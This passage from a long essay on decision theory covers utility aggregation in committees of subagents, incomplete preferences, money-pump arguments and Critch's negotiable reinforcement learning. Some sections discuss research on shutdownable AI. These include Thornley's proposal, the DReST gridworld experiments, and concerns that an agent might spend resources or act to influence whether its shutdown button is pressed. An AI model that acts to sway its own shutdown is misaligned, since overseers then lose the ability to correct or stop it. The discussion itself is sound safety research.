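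Philosophers have argued about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, as Harsanyi believed. The theorem adds up utility numbers, which may have nothing to do with well-being, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that John Broome calls this the standard objection. This objection matters less for a committee of subagents, because the claim is only about how the committee chooses. Its weights may reflect either bargaining power or welfare.

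### Why an efficient committee maximises a weighted sum

Harsanyi assumed that the group already maximises expected utility, which is the point in dispute about veto committees. Another derivation of the weighted sum assumes only that the members take every available joint gain.

Suppose that before trading begins, David and John choose a policy, which is a rule for responding to every possible offer. Each policy gives each of them some average utility, so we can plot it as a point on a graph. They can toss a weighted coin to choose between two policies, which lets them reach any point on the straight line between the two. The set of points they can reach is therefore convex.

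If the subagents take every available joint gain, their policy lies on the Pareto frontier of this set. Because the set is convex, we can draw a straight line through the policy's point with the whole set on or below it. Some weighted sum of the two utilities, with non-negative weights, is constant along this line. No reachable point lies above the line, so the chosen policy maximises that weighted sum.

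In the first pizza case, where mushroom and anchovy are equally likely at the start, the contract that removes both vetoes lies at a corner of the frontier. Many lines touch a corner, so any weight on David between 1/3 and 2/3 fits, with the rest on John. With equal weights, we can add their utilities, which gives cheese 0, mushroom 3, anchovy 4, pepperoni 5 and sausage 8.

In the second case, where anchovy is more likely at the start, the randomised contract lies on a straight stretch of the frontier. Only one line touches the frontier there, so the weights are fixed, and David's utility must count twice as much as John's. The weighted totals are then 0 for cheese, 4 for mushroom, 7 for both anchovy and pepperoni, and 12 for sausage. The committee is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, and the random draw decides whether it will swap one for the other. A maximiser of this weighted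 sum would do equally well by always or never making the swap, so the random draw matters only because it divides the gains between David and John.

### Dividing the gains

The weights therefore leave room for disagreement about the contract. In the second case, John and David both gain from any contract in which David concedes with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3, but John prefers a higher probability and David a lower one. Wentworth and Lorell's method gives 1/3 because it holds the chance of anchovy fixed. This is a convenient way to prove that a good contract exists, but it gives John no reason to settle for 1/3.

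Soares agreed that the utility functions alone cannot settle such questions, and thought the members also need a shared idea of what is fair. He suggested that each member might get a utility halfway between those of their best and worst deals. This would put David's probability of conceding at 5/12, midway between 1/6 and 2/3. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same answer if the disagreement point is having no contract.

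Lloyd Shapley's *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967) proposes a test that links the division of the gains to the weights. An outcome is acceptable only if we can rescale the members' utilities so that it both maximises their total and shares the profit equitably. At 5/12, David gains 0.09375 and John gains 0.1875. If we double David's utility, their gains are equal and the total is as large as it can be. The bargain therefore determines the weights, so nobody needs to know beforehand how much David's pleasure in anchovy counts against John's in pepperoni.

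### Larger committees

A larger committee has more weights to settle, but its members need not all negotiate at once. In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) studied groups in which each individual has complete preferences but larger coalitions may not. They assumed their Extended Pareto Rule: if two coalitions with no members in common both prefer x to y, so does their union.

Under this rule, the whole group must have complete preferences if certain pairs of members do. Suppose we draw a line between any two members who have complete preferences as a pair. If the lines connect everyone, directly or through others, the group's preferences are complete. A committee of nine has 36 pairs, but eight pairs with complete preferences are enough if they link all nine members.

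This is because a pair's agreement works like an exchange rate. Suppose one unit of Ann's utility counts as much as two of Bob's, and one unit of Bob's counts as much as three of Carol's. One unit of Ann's must then count as much as six of Carol's. With any other rate, the group could contradict itself by converting from Ann's units to Bob's to Carol's and back, as in currency arbitrage. In Baucells and Sarin's geometric description, the group's utility function must lie on the line between Carol's and the one that Ann and Bob share, and on the line between Ann's and the one that Bob and Carol share. These lines cross at one point, which determines the group's utility function.

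The result holds only if the members' utility functions differ enough. If the foundation's new trustee averages Mara's and Jon's figures, her utility function lies on the line between theirs. The two lines that should cross at a single point then coincide. Baucells and Shapley rule this out by requiring that, among any three members, no one's utility function is a combination of the other two's.

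Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, extended the result from pairs to coalitions of any size. If two coalitions share a member and both have complete preferences, their union does too, because the shared member fixes the exchange rate between them. This needs a stronger condition, that each member has a preference between some two options when no other member does. They give a four-person example where this condition fails. The coalition of members 1 and 2 and the coalition of members 2, 3 and 4 both have complete preferences, but the group of four does not.

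These theorems assume that enough pairs or coalitions in a committee have already completed their preferences, and show that agreement can then spread to the rest. They don't show that any pair or coalition will complete its preferences in the first place. In a committee of two, such as John and David, the only pair is the whole committee, so the theorems assume their conclusion.

### Agreement on a range of weights

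A committee can also settle its weights only partly. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, dropped Harsanyi's assumption that everyone's preferences are complete. They found that when the members have complete preferences but the group need not, the group has a set of weighted sums rather than one, and these work like the utility functions in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's set U. A set with one weighting gives an ordinary maximiser, a set with every possible weighting gives a veto committee, and many groups lie between the two.

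Suppose John and David agree only that David's weight should be between 0.4 and 0.6. This is enough to rank all five pizzas, because anchovy beats mushroom whenever David's weight is above 1/3, and pepperoni beats anchovy whenever it is below 2/3. But it isn't enough to rank all lotteries. For example, the committee might be offered a trade of anchovy for a lottery that yields sausage with probability p and cheese otherwise. With full vetoes, the committee has no preference about this trade when p is between 1/4 and 3/4. The partial agreement narrows this range to between 0.45 and 0.55.

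So a contract that ranks every pizza doesn't necessarily turn the committee into an expected utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell's argument also applies to lotteries, since the committee prefers a 51 per cent chance of sausage to a 50 per cent chance but ranks neither against anchovy. The members have a reason to close this gap in the committee's preferences too, but only if someone might offer them such lotteries. As the gap shrinks, the members gain less from closing it, and the gain may no longer justify the effort.

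Danan and colleagues also allowed the members to have incomplete preferences. The group's preferences can still be complete, and its utility function is then a weighted sum of one function from each member's set of utility functions. In the dialogue with Soares, Wentworth's side says that the traders in a market may be more like markets than like single agents. Such a committee of committees could still merge into one maximiser, but the merger would also have to settle the conflicts inside each member.

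### What could prevent a merger

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged several gaps in their argument, including that their subagents are inconsistently short-sighted. When an offer arrives, the subagents consider only whether they prefer the new pizza to the old one, but when they sign the contract they consider all the offers to come. This could describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences were shaped by a designer or by evolution to suit later offers. It fits less well if the subagents write the contract themselves. Thornley objected that an agent that also looks ahead while trading can avoid the missed gains without completing its preferences.

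Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is to let the subagents value each pizza partly for what they can later get for it. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is worth having even to someone who dislikes mushrooms. But its value falls as the chances to trade run out, and it falls further if there turn out to be fewer vegetarians than expected.

A contract that suited everyone at first may therefore stop doing so. Suppose John and David give up both vetoes because they think they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then learn that the chance of anchovy is 3/4. David now expects 2.5 with the contract and 2.625 without it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the members commit to a policy for responding to new information rather than to a fixed ranking.

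The members may also disagree about which offers are likely. If David puts the chance of starting with mushroom at 1/4 and John puts it at 3/4, no probabilities of conceding will appeal to both, although they might still find a deal by betting on their disagreement.

Even with shared beliefs, the bargaining can fail. David and John might each hold out for his preferred end of the range from 1/6 to 2/3 and never agree on a contract. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, a reader pointed to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem as a reason to expect this. The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good. If it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade whenever it would. Subagents who can't see each other's utilities face a similar problem, because David can get better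 terms by exaggerating his love of anchovy. The reader added that contracts may take a lot of resources to make, and another wondered whether subagents might dislike making deals enough to keep their preference gaps instead.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that if a market has no representative agent, its traders are missing joint gains, and a broker who arranged the right contract could keep a share of them. They ask economists, "If there's no representative agent, then why ain't you rich yet?" One possible answer is that the gains are too small to pay for finding the contract, explaining it to the traders and enforcing it.

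The argument is also weaker for subagents that can't negotiate. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth's side said that reasoning about ideal traders won't make the pancreas and the thalamus start trading energy. Soares accepted this and agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he expected highly capable systems to take sure gains.

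## Why incomplete preferences might last without loss

Elliott Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that an agent can take the sure gains that a veto committee misses and still keep its preferences incomplete. It only has to look ahead and remember what it has turned down.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, had already questioned the wider belief that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley did not dispute that advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, but he denied that this would make them utility maximisers.

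### What the coherence theorems assume

Thornley examined the theorems that people usually cite for this belief and found that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't concern losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability might accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but these arguments constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. According to this theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a positive chance. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

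Money-pump arguments might do better. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The whole case therefore depends on the money pump for completeness.

One commenter objected to Thornley's title and offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay for each switch between two states of the world. If no round trip has a positive total price, the agent can't have circular preferences. The commenter acknowledged that giving every switch a price already assumes completeness, and Thornley replied that the theorem rules out only circular preferences. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether anyone had been making the mistake Thornley described.

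### Two money pumps

Suppose the charitable foundation currently plans to build the clinic, which is worth 3 to Mara and 1 to Jon, while the library is worth 1 to Mara and 3 to Jon. A garden again adds 0.1 to the clinic's value for each trustee, and losing the car park subtracts 0.1.

In the single-souring money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested, the foundation can swap the clinic for the library, and then the library for a clinic without a car park. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a clinic that both trustees like less than the original.

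The single-sweetening money pump has the same first offer, but the second offer is a clinic with a garden. A foundation that refuses the first offer keeps the plain clinic when it could have had the better one.

We can compare three ways of handling the gap between clinic and library. The table shows where the foundation ends up.

| Rule | Single-souring pump | Single-sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
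| Keep the current plan unless both trustees agree | Clinic | Clinic |
| Toss a coin at each unranked offer | Clinic 1/2, library 1/4, clinic without car park 1/4 | Clinic 1/2, library 1/4, clinic with garden 1/4 |
| Rule out dominated sequences, then choose arbitrarily | Clinic or library | Library or clinic with garden |

The veto rule is safe in the souring pump because Mara blocks the first swap. She also blocks it in the sweetening pump, which leaves both trustees 0.1 worse off than they could have been. Tossing a coin can cause an avoidable loss in either pump. Thornley's rule, the last of them, never leaves the foundation with something worse than it could have had.

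### Remembering and looking ahead

To avoid a loss in the souring pump, the agent only needs to remember which options it has turned down. Thornley's policy is never to choose an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the clinic for the library, the foundation refuses the clinic without a car park because it likes that less than the original clinic. It has no preference between the library and the clinic without a car park, so it loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses.

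The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows the coming offers and can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between B and C, and prefers X to B. The policy forbids B, so the agent must choose C. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers X to C, so turning down X could only lead to something worse. The agent would have foreseen this and kept X, so it would never have faced the choice between B and C.

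An agent with Thornley's policy refuses any swap that would leave it with something worse than what it gave up. This responds to another reader's objection that a trader could still exploit such an agent by swapping its unranked goods in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, since the agent would have no reason to refuse.

Avoiding the sweetening pump also requires foresight. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule that Brian Weatherson had suggested for agents with several probability functions. The agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rules out a sequence if another available one ends with something at least as good on each of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

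In the sweetening pump, the foundation can end up with the plain clinic, the library or the clinic with a garden. The clinic with a garden dominates the plain clinic, so the foundation must accept the library when it is offered. It can then keep the library or trade it for the clinic with a garden, and it still ranks neither of these above the other.

Thornley thought this left Wentworth and Lorell with a dilemma. If an agent sees the later offer coming, it can use the Caprice Rule to avoid the loss. An agent that doesn't may miss out, but it won't know this, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He compared the second agent to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

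The remaining case is a far-sighted designer who builds a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepted that such a designer may sometimes gain by completing the agent's preferences, but not always. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face the sweetening pump or its mirror image, in which it must give up the library to reach a better library. The agent can't see past the first choice. If it picks the clinic with probability p, it misses a better option with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always 0.5, so giving it a firm preference doesn't help. If the sweetening pump instead has a probability of 0.6, a firm preference for the library lowers the risk to 0.4, while giving the agent foresight lowers it to zero.

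This answers the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences force it into losses, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep those gaps. Thornley conceded that an agent might be indifferent to filling them, because a new preference for the clinic over the library would never lead to a choice that the agent now dislikes. He called this a serious limitation of his shutdown proposal. He considered training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, but he wouldn't want to rely on that remedy.

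### Offers that may never come

Wentworth replied that an agent usually doesn't know which trades it will be offered, and that this, rather than foresight, is the real difficulty. He thinks small decision trees hide this problem by assuming that most trades will never happen.

Thornley answered by treating an uncertain future offer as part of a lottery. Suppose the foundation can swap the clinic for the library, and an offer of a clinic with a garden then follows with probability q. If the foundation would accept that offer, the swap is worth 1 + 2.1q to Mara and 3 − 1.9q to Jon, while keeping the clinic is worth 3 to Mara and 1 to Jon. Jon always favours the swap, but Mara favours it only if q is above about 0.95. At lower probabilities the two choices are unranked, so the foundation can keep the clinic without following a dominated strategy.

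A reader found this too lenient. The swap can't lead to anything that the foundation ranks below the clinic, and it may lead to something better. Surely, the reader thought, keeping the clinic is then a mistake. Thornley replied that a principle forbidding every such choice would produce circular preferences. The foundation's projects show how, if a coin toss decides what some of the options deliver:

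| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Library | Library |
| Second | Library without car park | Clinic with garden |
| Third | Clinic | Clinic |
| Fourth | Clinic without car park | Library with garden |

Here the car park and the garden are worth the same at either project. Each option is better than the next if the coin lands one way and unranked against it if the coin lands the other way. The fourth is related to the first in the same way, so the reader's principle ranks the options in a circle. A veto committee whose members maximise expected utility avoids the circle because they compare averages. For example, the second option is worth 2 to Mara on average and the first only 1, so she vetoes any move from the second to the first.

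An agent can leave some outcomes unranked and still have to rank some gambles over them, even when neither gamble can be shown to lose on a particular side of the coin. Suppose a toss decides which of two envelopes funds the clinic and which funds the library, and the first envelope also pays for a garden at whichever project it funds. However the coin lands, the agent doesn't rank the two results. But the first envelope offers equal chances of the two improved projects, while the second offers equal chances of the two plain ones. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that rationality requires preferring the first gamble in cases of this kind. The trustees would agree, since each values the first envelope at 2.1 on average and the second at 2.

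### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) formalized this idea in a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He called an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. He called it opportunistic, a stronger condition, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The veto committee is unexploitable, but the sweetening pump shows that it is not opportunistic.

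Petersen started from strong maximality, a rule that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option that it likes less than another. It then eliminates any option that it finds exactly as good as one already eliminated, and repeats this second step until no more can be eliminated. The second step matters only if preferences aren't transitive. A veto committee's preferences are transitive, so the foundation needs only the first step. Bradley's rule requires only Suzumura consistency, meaning that no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference.

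Petersen's own rule, dynamic strong maximality, applies this to plans and adds a condition about the past. A plan is acceptable at some point in a decision tree if it meets two conditions:

- It survives strong maximality among the plans still available.
- No other surviving plan was more choiceworthy earlier in the tree.

In the souring pump, suppose the foundation has already switched to the library. It doesn't rank the library against the clinic without a car park, so the first condition permits both. The second condition rules out the clinic without a car park, which was unacceptable at the outset because the foundation preferred the original clinic. The library was acceptable then, so it remains. Because the second condition only narrows the options that the first permits, the agent never has to choose something it likes less than another available option.

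The main result is that an agent with this rule is opportunistic, meaning that when it knows the decision tree, it can reach every strongly maximal result and no others, even if it keeps making new plans along the way. This extends to trees with chance events. For an agent that follows its favourite plan at each point, the extension assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards from the end of the tree doesn't need this assumption, but it does need Petersen's extra condition, because Bradley's rule alone can fail for it. The theorems also assume that the agent's preferences don't change.

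When a reader raised Wentworth's objection about decision trees, Petersen answered that his theorems put no limit on the size of the tree, the number of options or the agent's uncertainty. The agent may even be wrong about the tree. It may then miss something better, but Petersen attributed such mistakes to the agent's lack of knowledge and thought an agent with complete preferences would make them in the same kinds of situation.

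This answers the complaint about small trees, but it means the agent can't decide by looking only at its present options. Suppose two foundations both hold the library and are offered a clinic without a car park. If only one of them gave up a better clinic earlier, only that one has to refuse the offer. Like Wentworth's traveller, the agent has a hidden state, which here consists of the options it has given up.

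### Whether the gaps close over time

An agent that must avoid everything worse than what it has turned down might find its choices more and more restricted. After enough decisions, it might behave exactly like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen called this worry trammelling.

For agents that know what decisions they may face, Petersen and Eric Chen answered with a conceptual argument rather than a theorem. They distinguished between what an agent may choose, must choose and does choose. Suppose a mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way. Similarly, an agent that carries out one of several acceptable plans hasn't acquired a preference for that plan.

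Petersen proved some theorems about agents that don't foresee all their options. If a decision tree turns out to be larger than expected but contains no new outcomes, the agent's choice among acceptable outcomes is no more restricted than before. New outcomes can restrict it. Suppose the foundation chooses the library over the clinic, and only then learns that a clinic without a car park is also possible. It will now reliably keep the library, although it ranks neither above the other.

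Petersen also found a limit to this effect. Suppose the options divide into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The agent will then always remain free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes, namely the best options in each class.

This limit assumes that comparability is transitive, which makes it less useful for veto committees. The foundation can compare funding both projects with funding either the clinic or the library alone, but it can't compare the clinic with the library, so its options don't divide into classes. The same is true whenever a large enough bonus would make two incomparable options comparable, as it would for most committees. Petersen's limit suits preferences in which no bonus is large enough, such as those of an AI that never ranks an early shutdown against a late one.

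Wentworth made a different objection in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He thought Petersen had moved all the trammelling to the first moment, so that the agent somehow picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. For a problem such as shutdown, Wentworth cared about what the agent does, not what else it might have done.

An example adapted from Petersen shows what is right about this. Suppose the foundation makes two grants, choosing first between a plain clinic and a library with a garden, and then between a clinic with a garden and a plain library. If the trustees add up the values of the two grants, the four possible plans are worth the following.

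| Plan | Mara | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, then library | 4 | 4 |
| Clinic, then clinic with garden | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Library with garden, then clinic with garden | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Library with garden, then library | 2.1 | 6.1 |

Petersen's rule excludes only the first plan, which the third dominates. Each of the other plans is one that some utility maximiser would choose. A maximiser that gives Mara more weight would fund two clinics, one that gives Jon more weight would fund two libraries, and one that weighs them equally would fund both projects with gardens. No weights would make a maximiser choose the first plan. So someone who watches the foundation make these grants once can't tell it from a maximiser.

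Petersen replied that one run doesn't reveal a preference. If the foundation faced the same two decisions again, it might choose a different plan, whereas a maximiser with fixed weights that favour Mara would fund two clinics every time. Describing the foundation by a single set of weights would then lead to false predictions.

In the version of the pizza contract where John and David were equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, removing both vetoes raised both of their averages. An agent with the same two utility functions that plans before it knows its starting pizza must therefore rule out the veto policy under the Caprice Rule. If it can also toss a coin to choose between policies, it ends up on the Pareto frontier, where every policy maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether the agent also acquires weights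 that carry over to its next problem. Nothing in Thornley's or Petersen's argument requires it to.

The committee needs a binding contract to keep to its plan, but a single agent with a gap between mushroom and anchovy has no preference against continuing with its plan. As Thornley noted, an earlier plan only breaks a tie for such an agent, while someone with circular preferences would sometimes have to stick to a plan against a strict preference.

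### Staying put and accepting either

The two sides also mean different things by a gap. For Wentworth, the agent keeps whichever option it has, while for Thornley and Petersen it may choose either. (The difference also affects how the agent responds to an outsider's offer.)

No rule lets an agent stay put at every gap and also take every sure gain, because in the sweetening pump the only way to the better clinic is through the library. One of Petersen's readers saw this as a danger for the shutdown proposal, since an AI that reliably crosses a gap to get something better on the other side may sometimes act to influence whether it is shut down. Petersen answered that the agent could still end up on either side and would have no reason to push towards one of them. That is true of where the agent ends up, but it has to take the first step in the sweetening pump.

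An agent that is permitted to choose either of two options might still interfere with which one it gets. Suppose someone offers to swap the foundation's clinic for the library at a small fee. The foundation doesn't rank the clinic against a library that costs slightly more, so it may either refuse or pay. A maximiser that was indifferent between the clinic and the library would never pay. Wentworth wanted an AI that spends nothing to get its shutdown button pressed or to keep it unpressed, and Petersen agreed that his rule alone doesn't guarantee this. Thornley's proposal adds requirements about how the agent chooses under uncertainty.

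The Caprice Rule has a more basic problem when the committee has real members. If the foundation adopts it in the sweetening pump, it may stop at the library, which leaves Mara with 1 when her veto would have kept her at 3, so she has no reason to accept the rule. The trustees could instead let each member veto any plan whose final result is worse for them than what the foundation has now. Mara would then allow the first swap only as part of a plan to go on to the clinic with a garden. Both trustees would gain 0.1, and the foundation still wouldn't rank the clinic against the library. But Jon would rather stop once the foundation reaches the library, so this plan needs enforcement, as the pizza contract did.

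Petersen stressed that his results don't depend on subagents, and that building a group of several agents differs from building one agent with incomplete preferences. Wentworth suspected that the difference is small. He thought that if subagents would trade with one another, a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences would commit itself to act the same way, although he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example in which the agent itself strictly prefers to make such a commitment. His theorems imply that no such example exists for an agent that already follows his rule, because no other plan would predictably leave it better off. The members of a veto committee may well strictly prefer to commit, so the pressure to complete their preferences comes from combining gaps with short-sighted vetoes.

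### Evidence from trained AI systems

Some experiments bear on whether gaps in preferences last in practice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) sampled preferences from large language models. They reported that independently sampled preferences were highly coherent, and that this coherence emerges as models get larger. They concluded that such models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and proposed using utility functions to study and control them.

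If that pattern extends to the models' actions, it counts against the idea that more capable systems will keep many gaps by default. But preferences can be free of circles and still incomplete, as the foundation's are. A choice between two options also can't reveal a gap by itself. If a model picks each option half the time, an experimenter would need the sweetening test to tell a gap from indifference. A model that must name one option in every pair will answer even where it has no ranking, and a utility function fitted to those answers may describe how it breaks ties.

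A second line of research tries to train preference gaps into a system on purpose. Thornley proposed an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent would still care how well it does before shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues set out to produce this behaviour with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards.

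Their agents move around gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares, and collect coins. An agent can step on a button that postpones its shutdown and makes the game longer. Cullen and colleagues evaluate two qualities:

- Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length of game.
- Usefulness depends on how well the agent collects coins, judged against the most it could expect to collect in a game of that length.

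Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, or DReST, is meant to produce both. It gives less reward for lengths that the agent keeps choosing. Suppose that there are two possible lengths, that collecting every available coin earns 1, and that the reward halves if the agent chose the same length in the previous game. Two long games then earn 1.5 in total, while a long one and a short one earn 2. If an agent can't remember the previous game and chooses the long game with probability p each time, its expected total over two games is 2 − 0.5(p² + (1 − p)²). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1.75. The agent therefore does best by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting all the coins it can in either.

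This is a gap in Thornley's sense, where either option is acceptable. With two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time, whereas an agent that treated the gap as a reason to stay put would never press it. Experimenters can also run a sweetening test by adding a coin that the agent can reach only in the long game. If the agent still chooses each length half the time, it isn't behaving as if it were indifferent between the two.

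Even so, such behaviour has more than one explanation. The DReST reward assigns a single number to every sequence of lengths and coins over a series of games. An agent that maximises this reward has complete preferences over whole series, and it varies the length because doing so earns more reward. Its gap appears only when we look at one game at a time, much as the traveller's circle appeared only when we left out the route. Neutrality in a gridworld also doesn't show that a more capable system would keep its gaps if it could rewrite its own preferences, a limitation Thornley conceded.

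Success in these experiments also wouldn't show that the agent contains subagents. Cullen and colleagues reward the whole agent's behaviour, and neither of their measures refers to any parts. We can still represent the resulting preferences with a committee, but theorists disagree about its size. Suppose there are two histories in which nobody presses a shutdown button, one better than the other, and a third in which somebody presses it. Wentworth represented such preferences with two subagents, one that wants the button pressed and one that doesn't. Petersen counted five, using a theorem of Bradley's that includes every completion of the agent's preferences.

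## Negotiable reinforcement learning and subagents with different beliefs

So far, the subagents have mostly disagreed only about what they want. They may also disagree about what is likely to happen, which changes both the deals they can make and the agent that results. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied how two principals (people, companies or states) with different goals and beliefs could build one machine that acts for both. He had in mind two nations that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build one each, but he also mentioned a couple with a domestic robot. The same mathematics applies to a composite agent whose subagents have different beliefs.

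### Why the principals can't simply compromise

*On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, 1989) shows why a machine can't represent its principals by using one set of probabilities and one utility function, each somewhere between theirs. Suppose two Bayesians, each maximising expected utility using personal probabilities, differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but agree that some outcome is better than some other. A third Bayesian who stands in for both must satisfy the Pareto condition, meaning that it prefers whatever both of them prefer. The only Bayesian preferences that satisfy this condition are those of the first Bayesian and those of the second.

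For example, suppose two neighbours, Alice and Bob, share a garden. A rose bed is worth 2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and a bean bed is worth 1 to Alice and 2 to Bob. Alice gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.3. If they get a bed only in certain weather, its expected value to each of them is its value to that person multiplied by the probability that person gives to that weather.

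| Prospect | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose bed if it rains | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Rose bed if it stays dry | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Bean bed if it rains | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Bean bed if it stays dry | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto condition forces a compromise to value each prospect at a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values. With equal weights, a rose bed has a value of 2.1 in the rain and 0.9 in dry weather, which implies that rain has probability 0.7. But a bean bed has a value of 1.5 either way, which implies a probability of 0.5, and a Bayesian can have only one probability of rain. Other weights change both probabilities, but the two are equal only when one of the neighbours has a weight of zero.

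Averaging the subagents' beliefs and utilities leads to the same problem. An agent with the average belief (0.6) and the average utilities (1.5 for either bed) is indifferent to which bed goes with which weather. Suppose it must choose between two arrangements. The first gives roses if it rains and beans if it stays dry, and the second gives the reverse plus a bench worth 0.1 to everyone. The agent chooses the second because of the bench, but Alice values the first at 1.9 and the second at 1.2, and Bob values them at 1.7 and 1.4, so both prefer the first.

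Alice and Bob's shared preferences are transitive and satisfy independence, but they form only a partial order. As with the foundation's trustees, any pair of options they disagree about, such as a guaranteed rose bed and a guaranteed bean bed, remains unranked. The trustees agreed about probabilities, so any weight between them turned the foundation into an ordinary maximiser. Because Alice and Bob disagree about probabilities, they can become an ordinary maximiser only if one of them decides everything.

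One possible way around this problem is to let the value of a rose bed depend on the weather. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, a later paper by the same three researchers, considers this and concludes that, if the utilities are identifiable, a Bayesian compromise still exists only under very restrictive conditions.

Another approach is to let the group have one utility function but a range of probabilities, so that it leaves some options unranked. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds to the Pareto condition a requirement that the group judge one option at least as good as another only if at least one member does. Under both conditions, the group can give weight to everyone only if all members start with the same single set of probabilities. The conditions conflict because the Pareto condition keeps the group's range of probabilities narrow,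 while the added condition requires a wide one. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the Pareto condition alone, for members who each find several sets of probabilities plausible. If no set is among the most plausible for everyone, a planner has to follow one member's preferences, even if the members' views are very close.

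### A bet about the colour of a cake

Critch kept the Pareto condition but dropped the requirement that the machine have a single set of beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares how the cake looks, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's sensors will show a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that they will show a green one.

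Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from an equal split.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do this. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives everything to Alice if her weight is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two divisions and could use the colour to break the tie, but one of the principals would still expect at most 20.

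### The weight-shifting rule

Critch derived the form that every Pareto optimal policy must take. A policy covers every possible sequence of observations and actions, and each principal judges it before the machine starts, using their own beliefs and utility function. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both principals.

The machine can also choose between policies at random before it starts. As with the pizza contracts, every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum:

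w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

Here E₁ is an average taken with Alice's probabilities and E₂ an average taken with Bob's.

Next, we can divide each average according to what the machine might observe. Let P₁(h) be the probability that Alice gave in advance to a series of observations h, given the machine's actions, and let P₂(h) be Bob's. The contribution of h to the total is:

w₁P₁(h) × E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h) × E₂[U₂ | h]

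Once the machine has seen h, it can no longer affect what it would have done after other observations, so it can only choose the action that maximizes this expression, given how it will act later. Working backwards from the last decision determines the whole policy.

The expression contains both parts of Critch's result. The machine predicts how well an action will serve Alice using Alice's beliefs, and how well it will serve Bob using Bob's. It also multiplies each principal's original weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the machine has observed. If the principals have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

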